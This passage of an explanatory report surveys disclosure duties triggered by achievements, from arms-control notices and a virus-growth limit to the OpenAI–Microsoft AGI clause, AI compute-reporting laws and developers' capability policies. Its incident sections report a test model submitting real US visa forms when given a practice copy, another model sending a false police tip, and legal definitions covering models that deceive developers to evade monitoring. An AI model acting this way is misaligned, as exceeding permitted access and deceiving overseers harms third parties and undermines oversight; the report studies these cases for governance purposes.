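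Other states receive some written information before the demonstration. OSCE's *Vienna Document 1994* (1994), an earlier version of the agreement, requires each state to report by 15 December which major weapons it plans to deploy the following year. The data on a new type are due with the first such plan or, at the latest, when the state first deploys the weapon. A state that planned to deploy a new tank in March would send the data by the previous December and could hold the demonstration as late as the following March.

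The data describe the equipment more than its performance. For a new tank, the state gives the gun's calibre, the tank's weight and the width of its tracks, and says whether it has features such as night vision, additional armour or snorkelling equipment. It does not have to give the gun's accuracy or the strength of the armour. For a new combat aircraft, it gives only the type, the name and any built-in armament. The state reports performance figures only for bridge-laying vehicles, giving the length of the bridge and the load it can carry. The list has no entry for ballistic missiles or warships.

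The deploying state judges whether a weapon is a new type and when deployment began. It has little to gain by cheating on either point, since other armies will see the weapon in use anyway and a demonstration might attract foreign buyers. The cost of organising a demonstration is a more obvious reason not to hold one. The OSCE explains that the 2011 revision allowed states to hold a demonstration before formal deployment so that they could combine it with other events and save money. A demonstration lets foreign officers see a weapon up close, which photographs cannot replace, but it may come years too late to warn them that a rival has gained a new ability.

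### Nuclear-weapon status and Israel's silence

The NPT's test of attainment leaves little room for argument. A nuclear-weapon state is one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so by then, so no other state can qualify. India exploded a device in 1974, Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006, and none gained the status. The cut-off date removed an incentive to test, because a state could not win legal recognition by exploding a device later.

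The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has no procedure for announcing a new nuclear weapon. Members without nuclear weapons have promised not to acquire any, so any of them that announced one would be admitting a violation. States outside the treaty have no duty to give notice. The closest the treaty comes to requiring a warning is its rule that a member that wants to leave must give three months' notice and explain why. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and said then that it had no intention of making nuclear weapons. In February 2005 it announced that it had made them. It chose the dates of both announcements itself, and it did not test a bomb until October 2006.

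Israel has never joined the NPT. Its governments instead promised not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East, and for years nobody defined the word. Its meaning became a pressing question in 1968, when Israel was negotiating to buy American F-4 Phantom jets. That January, according to *Israel crosses the threshold* (2006), the State Department's official view was that Israel had "not embarked on a program to produce a nuclear weapon". The department grew less confident of this over the following months. American officials thought the sale was their last good chance to get Israel to sign the NPT, which had just opened for signature.

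Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary of defence, led the negotiations with Israel's ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that Warnke tried and failed to make the jets conditional on an Israeli signature. He also asked Rabin to agree that Israel's promise meant not possessing nuclear weapons. Rabin replied that a weapon had to be tested and publicly declared before it counted as introduced. According to Cohen and Burr (2006), Warnke concluded from this definition that Israel already had the bomb.

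Under Warnke's definition, Israel would have broken its promise on the day it completed a weapon, a date that only a few Israelis would have known, whereas under Rabin's it could have built a whole arsenal and kept its promise, provided that it did not both test a weapon and announce it. Rabin's definition also could not have triggered a declaration duty, because it made a declaration part of the event, so a state would have owed an announcement only after it had already made one.

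In February 1969, Warnke warned the new administration's Defense Secretary, Melvin Laird, that the Israeli programme was the "single most dangerous phenomenon" in the region. Burr and Cohen (2014), in *DOD's Paul Warnke Warned in Early 1969 that Israeli Nuclear Program is*, write that President Nixon overrode a near consensus among senior officials about the threat. In a decision of 5 February, listed by the National Security Archive, Nixon had also forbidden officials to plan any pressure on other countries to sign or ratify the NPT.

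By July the American government understood the Israeli position well. In a memo quoted by Ynetnews, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told the president that Israel had repeated its promise when it signed the contract for the Phantom jets, but plainly took the promise to permit possession. Kissinger thought Israel would take Washington seriously only if Washington was ready to withhold something Israel badly needed, and that the Phantoms were the best candidate. Two senior officials then pressed Rabin on the meaning of the promise, the NPT and Israel's missiles. According to History News Network, Rabin did not answer and proposed leaving the issue to a meeting between Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir.

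Just before Meir's visit, the State Department advised Nixon that Israel "might very well now have a nuclear bomb". Nixon and Meir met on 26 September 1969. No written record of their conversation is available, but later documents suggest that Meir promised Israel would not test a nuclear weapon or declare that it had one. The two governments thus agreed, in effect, not to announce a probable nuclear weapon.

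Israel had clear reasons to stay silent. If it had announced its capability, it could have lost the jets, faced more pressure to sign the NPT and given its Arab neighbours a reason to seek their own bombs or Soviet protection. Rumour alone provided some deterrence. The United States also had reasons to avoid an announcement. Fox News' *Newly released documents show Nixon White House concerns about Israeli nukes* reports that officials considered having Washington say it "had no complicity" in the programme, but doubted that this would persuade anyone. They told Nixon that "the Arabs will assume that we could have stopped Israel". An open declaration would also have forced Nixon to choose between punishing an ally and showing, before the NPT had entered into force, that a new nuclear power would face no penalty.

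Israel therefore judged its own attainment, and the United States, the government best placed to contradict it, preferred not to. If the aim was to avoid an open nuclear rivalry, the understanding had some success, since Israel has never acknowledged a weapon or a test. In September 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash over the South Atlantic that some analysts attribute to an Israeli test, but Washington never publicly settled on an explanation. The understanding was useless for informing other states, as both governments intended.

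### A tenfold limit on virus growth

A grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to EcoHealth Alliance provides the clearest example of a duty with an achievement trigger. EcoHealth, a New York research organisation, studied bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. The researchers gave a bat virus called WIV1 the spike proteins of other bat coronaviruses. Coronaviruses use these proteins to enter cells. To learn whether the altered viruses could threaten people, the researchers then infected mice that carried a human version of the protein to which the spikes attach.

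NIH approved the mouse experiments in July 2016 on one condition, which a congressional *Letter to Dr. Lawrence Tabak* (2022) describes. If an altered virus grew more than one log in any group of mice, EcoHealth had to stop the experiments immediately and report to NIH. One log is a factor of ten, and the comparison was with the parent virus:

log10 (growth of altered virus ÷ growth of WIV1) > 1

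The condition specified a number, a named party and a deadline, far more than most achievement triggers do. It also covered unexpected results, whereas the government's main safeguard at the time, a special review before funding, depended on what officials expected the research to produce. NIH decided that the bat viruses did not need that review because nobody had shown that they infected humans (NIH, 2021). It added the growth condition "out of an abundance of caution", so that an unexpected result would prompt a second look.

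PolitiFact reports that the altered virus reached a viral load 1,000 to 10,000 times that of WIV1. That is an increase of three to four logs, and the condition required work to stop at anything above one. Zimmer and Mueller (2021) add that the final progress report described altered viruses that killed infected mice at higher rates than WIV1 did. NIH says the viruses in these experiments were genetically very distant from SARS-CoV-2, the cause of COVID-19, so the breach of the condition is not evidence about the origin of the pandemic.

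In October 2021 Lawrence Tabak, then NIH's principal deputy director, told Congress that EcoHealth had failed to report the growth immediately. NIH also said that EcoHealth had filed its final report in August 2021, nearly two years past a deadline of 120 days after the work ended. These were breaches of separate duties, because the final report was due by a calendar date, while the growth itself triggered the duty to report immediately.

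EcoHealth denied the charge, saying it had reported the data "as soon as we were made aware", in its fourth-year report in April 2018. It also argued that the measurements counted copies of the virus's genetic material rather than infectious virus, and that the difference between the viruses had disappeared by the end of the experiment. EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, testified that the final report was late because NIH's online system had locked EcoHealth out. The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic's *SSCP Letter to NIH* (2024) contrasts that claim with the testimony of Michael Lauer, an NIH official who carried out a forensic audit, found no evidence of a lockout and said EcoHealth could have filed on time.

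The evidence supports NIH on the late report, but NIH and EcoHealth share the blame more evenly on the growth condition. If the 2018 report contained the data, NIH had them for more than three years before it complained, and its staff either missed their importance or did not read them. NIH had also given EcoHealth little guidance on how to comply. The condition did not specify whether "growth" meant genetic material or infectious virus, or on which day after infection to measure it. EcoHealth's reply still does not fully answer the charge, because an annual report is a poor substitute for an immediate notice. A result of three or four logs also exceeded the limit by enough that a cautious recipient would have asked NIH about it.

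EcoHealth had to judge the result first, but reporting it would have halted the experiments and invited a review that might have ended the funding. The duty had a further weakness, as EcoHealth's phrase "made aware" suggests. The laboratory in Wuhan handled the mice and saw the numbers first, but EcoHealth owed the notice. NIH, as the second judge, could have caught the problem by reading the reports when they arrived and following up on the missing one, but its staff did not do so until years later. By then the duty had failed, since its purpose was to stop the work for a review. The US health department suspended EcoHealth from federal funding in May 2024 and barred it for five years in January 2025, too late to pause the experiments.

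The US government has since changed the general rules. Under a federal policy of May 2024, researchers were to keep checking their work for dangerous results after it had begun, instead of relying only on a forecast. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace that policy within 120 days and to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The order covers research that could have serious consequences for society and that either seeks or achieves certain outcomes, such as making a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible. The word "achieves" extends the order to unplanned gains. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. This penalty makes concealment riskier, but researchers still have a reason to conceal an unexpected gain, because they may lose the project if they report it.

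### The OpenAI–Microsoft clause on artificial general intelligence

For almost seven years, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology depended on an AI achievement. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 in return for rights that excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most of what people can do. The clause gave OpenAI more a power to declare AGI than a duty to do so, but like a duty triggered by an achievement, it required a way to decide whether the achievement had happened.

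The contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes its definition of AGI, "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI had used nearly the same words in the charter it published in April 2018. The wording suits a mission statement better than a contract because it is ambiguous. If a model beats most accountants and programmers but cannot repair a boiler, whether it meets the definition depends on whether "most" refers to jobs, tasks or wages, whether physical work counts, and whether the model must outperform an average worker or an expert.

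The companies later added a profit figure. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a report by The Information that under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. This test measures earning power rather than capability, though it looks more objective. A company could earn $100 billion from a narrow product that many people buy, while a far more capable system might earn nothing because its owner kept it in-house. The test also concerned the *ability* to generate profits, so OpenAI might have tried to meet it with a forecast instead of accounts.

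OpenAI had the right to decide first whether it had reached AGI, and it stood to gain by declaring that it had. *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation* (Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati) describes the risk to Microsoft that OpenAI's board would decide its AI could outsmart humans and then cut off access. By then Microsoft had built a range of products on OpenAI's models. According to GeekWire, evidence from the trial showed that in January 2023 Microsoft's president projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion.

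EcoHealth and Israel had reasons to keep quiet about an achievement, whereas OpenAI had a reason to announce one too early. To address this, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in October 2025 that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). The announcement did not explain who would choose the panel, what evidence it would see or how long it could take. The panel would act only after OpenAI made a declaration, so Microsoft could not ask for a ruling if it thought OpenAI was delaying a declaration.

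That design was reasonable for a commercial dispute in which the danger was a false claim, but it would do much less for safety. A developer that must tighten security or report to a regulator when its model becomes dangerous has an incentive to deny that this has happened, and a panel that reviews only the developer's declarations would then have nothing to review.

The October agreement also included an activity trigger based on training compute. It allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI by itself. But if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI had declared AGI, its models would be subject to compute thresholds. OpenAI said these thresholds were much larger than the systems then used to train leading models. The companies needed a limit that could apply before anyone agreed on whether AGI existed, and a limit on the size of a training system can do that.

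OpenAI and Microsoft amended their agreement again on 27 April 2026. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* reports that OpenAI's payments stay at 20% of its revenue, and GeekWire cites a report that they are capped at a total of $38 billion. The table compares the new terms, as announced by Microsoft (2026), with those of October 2025.

| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
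| Payments from OpenAI to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap, whatever OpenAI's technical progress |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
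| Sale of OpenAI's models through other cloud companies | Restricted until AGI | Allowed |

Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead, and the new terms mostly support this. The payments and the exclusive rights no longer depend on AGI, and Microsoft's announcement does not use the term. But the announcement does not make clear whether the research rights still end when a panel verifies AGI. As recently as February 2026, the two companies said in a joint statement that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged.

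OpenAI never declared AGI while the payments depended on it, so the panel never had to rule. Because of the clause, both companies still had to negotiate knowing that one might announce a result the other could not check. They removed most of that uncertainty by replacing the achievement trigger with fixed dates and a sum of money.

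## Laws that require AI developers to report training runs

The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft depended on someone judging what an AI system could do. Lawmakers who want early notice of powerful models have mostly relied instead on training compute, which a developer can estimate before it has a model to test. Under both a 2023 US executive order and the EU's AI Act, a large enough training run triggered a duty to notify. The newer US state laws use training compute only to decide which companies they cover.

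### The American order of 2023

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required companies to keep the federal government informed if they were training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data such as DNA sequences. The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. No model on the market had crossed the 10^26 threshold at the time, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026).

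A company had to describe the training, its protections against theft, and who held the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The government was ready to start collecting test results by late January 2024, according to *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024). Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power, which amounts to a holdings declaration.

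The test results were part of the report but did not trigger the duty to report. The order set no separate deadline for reporting alarming results.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. A company would have declared any training run above 10^26 operations that it planned for the next six months. The department would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

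xAI's Grok 3, released a month later, was the first model known to have passed the threshold. xAI must have planned the training run, and probably carried out most of it, while the order was still in force. The order's reporting duty therefore probably applied to Grok 3, whereas a duty triggered by release would not have. The reports were confidential, so outsiders cannot confirm that xAI sent one.

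### The European presumption

The EU's AI Act puts a general-purpose model in its "systemic risk" category if the model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which the Act calls "high-impact capabilities". This is formally an achievement trigger, but the Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, so in practice a developer can work out whether its model falls in the category by calculating its training compute.

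The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after the condition is met "or it becomes known that it will be met". The notice must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. If the model does not exist yet, that information can only be an estimate of compute.

The wording about future knowledge moves the reporting duty back to the planning stage, as the modified Code 3.1 did for nuclear plants. Outsiders cannot easily tell when a developer settled on its plan, which was also the difficulty at Fordow.

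A developer can contest the presumption by submitting arguments with its notice that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficiently supported, it rejects them and the model stays in the category. Contesting the presumption is harder for a developer that gives notice at the planning stage, because it has no model to test and must rely on a forecast or on some feature of the design.

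The Commission can also designate a model that nobody has reported to it, including one trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria include test results and the number of users as well as compute. A developer with new reasons can ask for a reassessment six months after the designation. The Commission must also publish a list of the models in the category, though the law protects trade secrets.

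Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, training compute includes pre-training, later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. The developer should estimate this total before the main pre-training run begins. A company that modifies someone else's model generally counts as the developer of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

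The notice duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not fine anyone for ignoring it. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### When the European notice falls due

Developers usually estimate the compute for a language model with a simple formula:

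training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments in the training text. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it.

Suppose a company plans a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

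If the run takes 90 days at a steady rate, it uses 4 × 10^23 FLOP a day and passes the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP on day 25. The duty to notify arises much earlier. If the company settles the plan on 1 March and starts training on 1 June, its notice is due by 15 March. The Commission would then have more than three months' warning before the run passed the threshold on 25 June, and more than five months' before the run ended on 29 August and anyone could test the finished model.

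The company might argue that it was not sure of its plan until the day training began. Even then, the notice would be due by 15 June, ten days before the model was expected to reach the threshold. If the run failed on day 20 and the company abandoned it, it would have given notice of a model that never reached the threshold. The only harm would be a little lost time for the Commission.

The same model would be well below the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. At 4 × 10^23 FLOP a day, the company would have to train for 250 days to reach it.

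### What California, New York and Illinois require

State laws still use the 10^26 figure from Biden's order, which is no longer in force. California adopted it in 2025 (DLA Piper, 2025), and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces the Illinois figure to the same order. California's law took effect in January 2026. The New York and Illinois laws start on 1 January 2027, according to both *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

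The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) calls a model trained with more than 10^26 operations a "frontier model". A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training one, and a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million the year before. The law can therefore apply to a company from the first day of a run, but it does not require the company to tell anyone that the run has started. The laws of New York and Illinois do not require this either.

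Other events trigger the companies' reporting duties. The table sorts the main duties by trigger. It draws on the text of the California law, the Illinois General Assembly's bill for the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the comparison in KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) and Digital Policy Alert's summary of the New York law.

| What the developer must provide | States | Trigger | Deadline |
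|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of the company's identity, owners and contacts (large developers) | New York, Illinois | Activity: working on or operating frontier models in the state | In advance, then every two years in New York and every year in Illinois |
| Public report on a model, with summaries of risk assessments from large developers | All three | Activity: releasing a new or substantially modified model | At or before release |
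| Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use (large developers) | All three | Calendar date | Normally every three months |
| Report of a critical safety incident | All three | Incident | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

The statement in the first row comes closest to a notice before training. Illinois prohibits large developers from developing a frontier model in the state without one. The statement must list addresses, three contact people and, for a private company, anyone who owns 5% or more, but it contains nothing about the model.

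The laws define a critical safety incident narrowly. Three of the four kinds involve actual harm, such as a death after someone steals a model's weights. The fourth requires no harm and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Reporting this kind of incident is close to reporting a model's capabilities and tendencies. But the definition excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it, which is where developers are most likely to see it.

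None of the three laws requires developers to notify the state when a model crosses a capability threshold, although large developers must publish a framework explaining how they set and assess these thresholds. Suppose a company in California finds in testing that an unreleased model can give expert-level help with a chemical weapon. The company has no incident to report because nobody has been hurt, and it does not have to publish a report because it has not released the model. The finding might appear in the next quarterly summary, but that covers only risks from the company's own use of the model, and the company may judge that its staff are unlikely to build chemical weapons. It could therefore lawfully keep the result to itself until release.

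New York and Illinois go further than California in other respects. Illinois has a fairly strict trigger for its 72-hour deadline, which starts when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened, even if it is not certain. Illinois also requires yearly independent audits, although these and the frameworks do not start until January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York can fine a repeat offender up to $3 million for each violation, compared with up to $1 million in California, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

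Supporters of these laws would say they are meant to produce evidence, not raise alarms. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three states, presents mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies check what they say. This is a fair defence of the public reports, but it is less convincing for a dangerous ability found before release, because the state has nothing to verify until the company discloses something.

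### Incident reports to Washington

The federal government added its own demand in October 2026, after an incident at Anthropic. The company had told a model under test to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. It did this 20 times between May and August. All the applications were incomplete, and the department processed none of them. Anthropic itself reported the incident to the government.

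The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. It called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. Aydogan (2026), citing an Axios report, noted in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that the statement included no penalty or means of enforcement. A company that stayed silent would therefore face more political than legal risk. At its first formal meeting a few days later, the task force assigned Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, to design the reporting process.

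Three federal agencies published more detailed, voluntary guidance the next day. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains the guidance's central term, the control incident, as an event in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and so compromises the limits its operator set. Such an event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The guidance also covers near-misses, which create a foreseeable risk of a control incident without becoming one.

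That is much wider than the state definitions. The visa applications probably fit it, but they would hardly qualify as a critical safety incident in California, because they caused no deaths or billion-dollar loss and do not seem to have involved deceiving Anthropic.

Even a broad duty to report depends on the company noticing the incident. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard in early October. A deadline that runs from discovery would not have shortened most of that delay. Hoefer also thinks companies have a reason not to write frank reports, because a plaintiff or prosecutor could use them to show what the company knew and when.

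### A duty to report dangerous capabilities

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), the bill would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, as well as security breaches and safety incidents, to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of discovering them. The Commerce Department would choose which models to cover and set the reporting thresholds after consulting developers and other experts. It would have 48 hours to report the most serious incidents to congressional leaders.

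The bill's provision on capabilities is a real achievement trigger. The company in the California example would have to report its chemical weapon result within a week of discovering it, even if it never released the model. But because the deadline runs from discovery, a developer could delay reporting by testing late, unless another rule required it to test. The Commerce Department would have the hardest task, which is deciding what level of ability counts as dangerous.

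### Disclosing the use of AI in AI research

The amount of compute used in a training run does not show whether people or AI designed the run. In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. This would give the federal government a closer look at AI's role in that work (DiMolfetta 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Ziosi raises the same concern about California, which will need to address the possibility that AI takes over AI research completely and progress speeds up sharply.

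A duty to report the use of AI in AI development would also be triggered by an activity, but unlike a training run, this activity has no clear beginning. Engineers who use AI to write code use it all day, so a duty triggered by any use would apply permanently and produce uninformative reports. Drafters could instead require regular figures, such as the share of experiments that AI systems plan and run without a person. A sudden rise in that share might warn a government that more capable models were coming, even if no single training run was unusually large.

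### How well training compute tracks capability

The case against compute thresholds has grown stronger since 2023. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank wary of broad regulation, argues that the original choice of 10^26 had no strong technical basis. Its more important objection is that developers keep finding ways to achieve the same capability with less training compute.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which matched one of OpenAI's leading models on several mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model, V3, which uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, training V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold and about 3% of the American one. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* cautions that the often-quoted training cost of $6 million understates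 what DeepSeek spent, because many experiments came before the final run. This matters less here than in an argument about money, since a company that copies the finished method does not have to repeat the experiments.

On paper, post-training weakens compute as a proxy for ability less than one might expect. California and Illinois count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) towards the 10^26-operation threshold, and the EU counts them too, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by moving work from the first stage of training to a later one. But a small amount of later training can add a lot of ability, and the laws count operations rather than improvement. It is also unclear how California's law applies to a start-up that fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model. The wording includes the original run in the total, which could make a small company a frontier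 developer. The EU's one-third rule avoids that result.

Distillation is a bigger gap. Suppose a company has its 400-billion-parameter model write 2 trillion tokens of text and then trains a 70-billion-parameter model on them. Writing the text takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 1.6 × 10^24 operations. Training the smaller model takes 8.4 × 10^23. Even if the company counts both, as the European guidelines suggest, the total is only about a quarter of the EU threshold, yet the new model may have learned much of what the larger one can do.

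New York's original law covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute, but the amendments of March 2026 removed that provision. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended law as closely tracking California's. CSIS thinks removing the provision was sensible, because a rule that names one technique won't cover the next. That is true, but the amended law no longer covers distilled models either.

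The laws also do not count the compute a model uses after training. A 400-billion-parameter model that writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning to solve one problem uses about 8 × 10^16 operations, a negligible fraction of the compute used to train it. A billion such problems would take 8 × 10^25 operations, more than twice the training total. A developer or a customer can increase this use at any time without triggering a notice.

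Critics also complain that the thresholds will cover too many models. The Center for Data Innovation cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI was tracking only three such models (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5), with about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

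Those three models are probably not the only ones above the threshold, because leading developers rarely publish their training compute and Epoch AI can include only models whose compute it has estimated. Anthropic's Mythos is not among them, although the company restricted its release in April 2026 after the model reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. Perhaps Anthropic trained it with less compute than the threshold, but more likely outsiders do not have the figure. If so, only the developer and any government that can demand the figure can easily check training compute, which is supposed to be easy to check.

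### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of this. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study AI governance, argued in 2024 that training compute should serve as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and that evaluations should then determine what to do about them. Compute suits this purpose because a regulator can compare the figure with chip purchases and cloud bills, and a small company can tell at once that the rules do not apply to it.

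This answers the complaint that the rules cover too many models quite well, if there is a second stage. The EU has one, because a developer can contest the presumption. The American state laws have no such procedure, so they cover any company above the threshold, however harmless its model. Their duties are fairly light, though, and the heaviest apply only to companies with large revenues.

The reply is much weaker for dangerous models below the threshold, because the filter never selects them for evaluation. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, in 2024, he warned that a law focused on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security while smaller ones became just as dangerous. A year later he signed a law with the same 10^26 threshold. The new law's opening findings state that smaller developers' models may pose catastrophic risks in future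 and that California may then need more legislation.

The EU can designate a smaller model without a new law, if it learns of the model in time. California's drafters considered and then dropped a weaker provision, under which the attorney general would have proposed a remedy to the legislature.

The other remedy is to change the threshold, and the procedures for this also differ. The Commission can amend its threshold itself. New York's regulator can make rules, while California's technology department can only recommend changes to the legislature. But even a regulator with full power to change the threshold would have reason both to raise it as training runs grow, so that it does not cover hundreds of ordinary models, and to lower it as training becomes more efficient.

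The Center for Data Innovation wants a federal body to write a definition based on capabilities and keep it up to date. Capabilities are the right basis for a definition, and the EU's legal category already uses a similar basis. But a developer could find out whether it was covered only by evaluating its model, so the law would still need a simpler test to specify who must evaluate, and when.

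## How AI developers announce that a model has reached a capability threshold

The largest AI developers already evaluate their models for dangerous abilities under policies that they wrote and can change. When a company announces that a model has reached a capability threshold in its policy, it is in effect making an achievement-triggered declaration, though usually no law requires it to.

### What the policies say

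OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, and it sets two capability levels for each. A High model makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A Critical model creates an unprecedented danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards during development too. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

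OpenAI first decides which scores on its automated tests will serve as warnings, then runs the tests. The results go to its Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders. The group then decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or asks for slower work, such as laboratory studies. It can decide that the model has not crossed the threshold even if a score is above the warning level.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has four thresholds, none of which concerns cyberattacks. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for new ones. Another concerns AI systems with enough access and independence to sabotage important work, and the last concerns AI that automates research.

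The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from 2023, listed the safeguards that each capability level would require. Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not put them in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic replaced that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, discussing whether it has crossed any of the thresholds. Its main reporting duty therefore follows a schedule, with some exceptions for new models.

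The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Each level has a lower alert threshold, meant to give warning before a model becomes dangerous. In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical capability level.

None of the three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, firmly promises to tell a government when a model reaches a capability threshold. In version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, Anthropic promised to notify a relevant US government body if a model needed more than the standard protections. That was the closest any of them came to a duty to report a capability to a government, but the current version does not contain it. OpenAI promises to publish its findings for major releases. Google DeepMind says it aims to share information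 with the authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to the public. A company that trusted its own safeguards could decide that the risk was not "unmitigated" and not tell the authorities.

### Acting before the evidence is conclusive

The table lists the main announcements by Anthropic and OpenAI since May 2025.

| Date | Model | Area | What the company said |
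|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Could not rule out that it had reached the threshold |
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | Biological and chemical weapons | Treated as High, as a precaution |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | Cyberattacks | Treated as High, as a precaution |
| 7 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Cyberattacks | Too dangerous for general release, though no formal threshold applied |
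| 7 August 2026 | Astra (OpenAI) | Cyberattacks | Could not rule out that it was Critical |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra (OpenAI) | Cyberattacks | Met the Critical threshold |

Only the last of these announcements states outright that a model had reached a threshold in the company's policy. The first was worded cautiously because of a rule in Anthropic's policy at the time. To keep a new model under its standard protections, Anthropic had to show that the model was well below each threshold. Otherwise, it had to act as though the model had crossed one.

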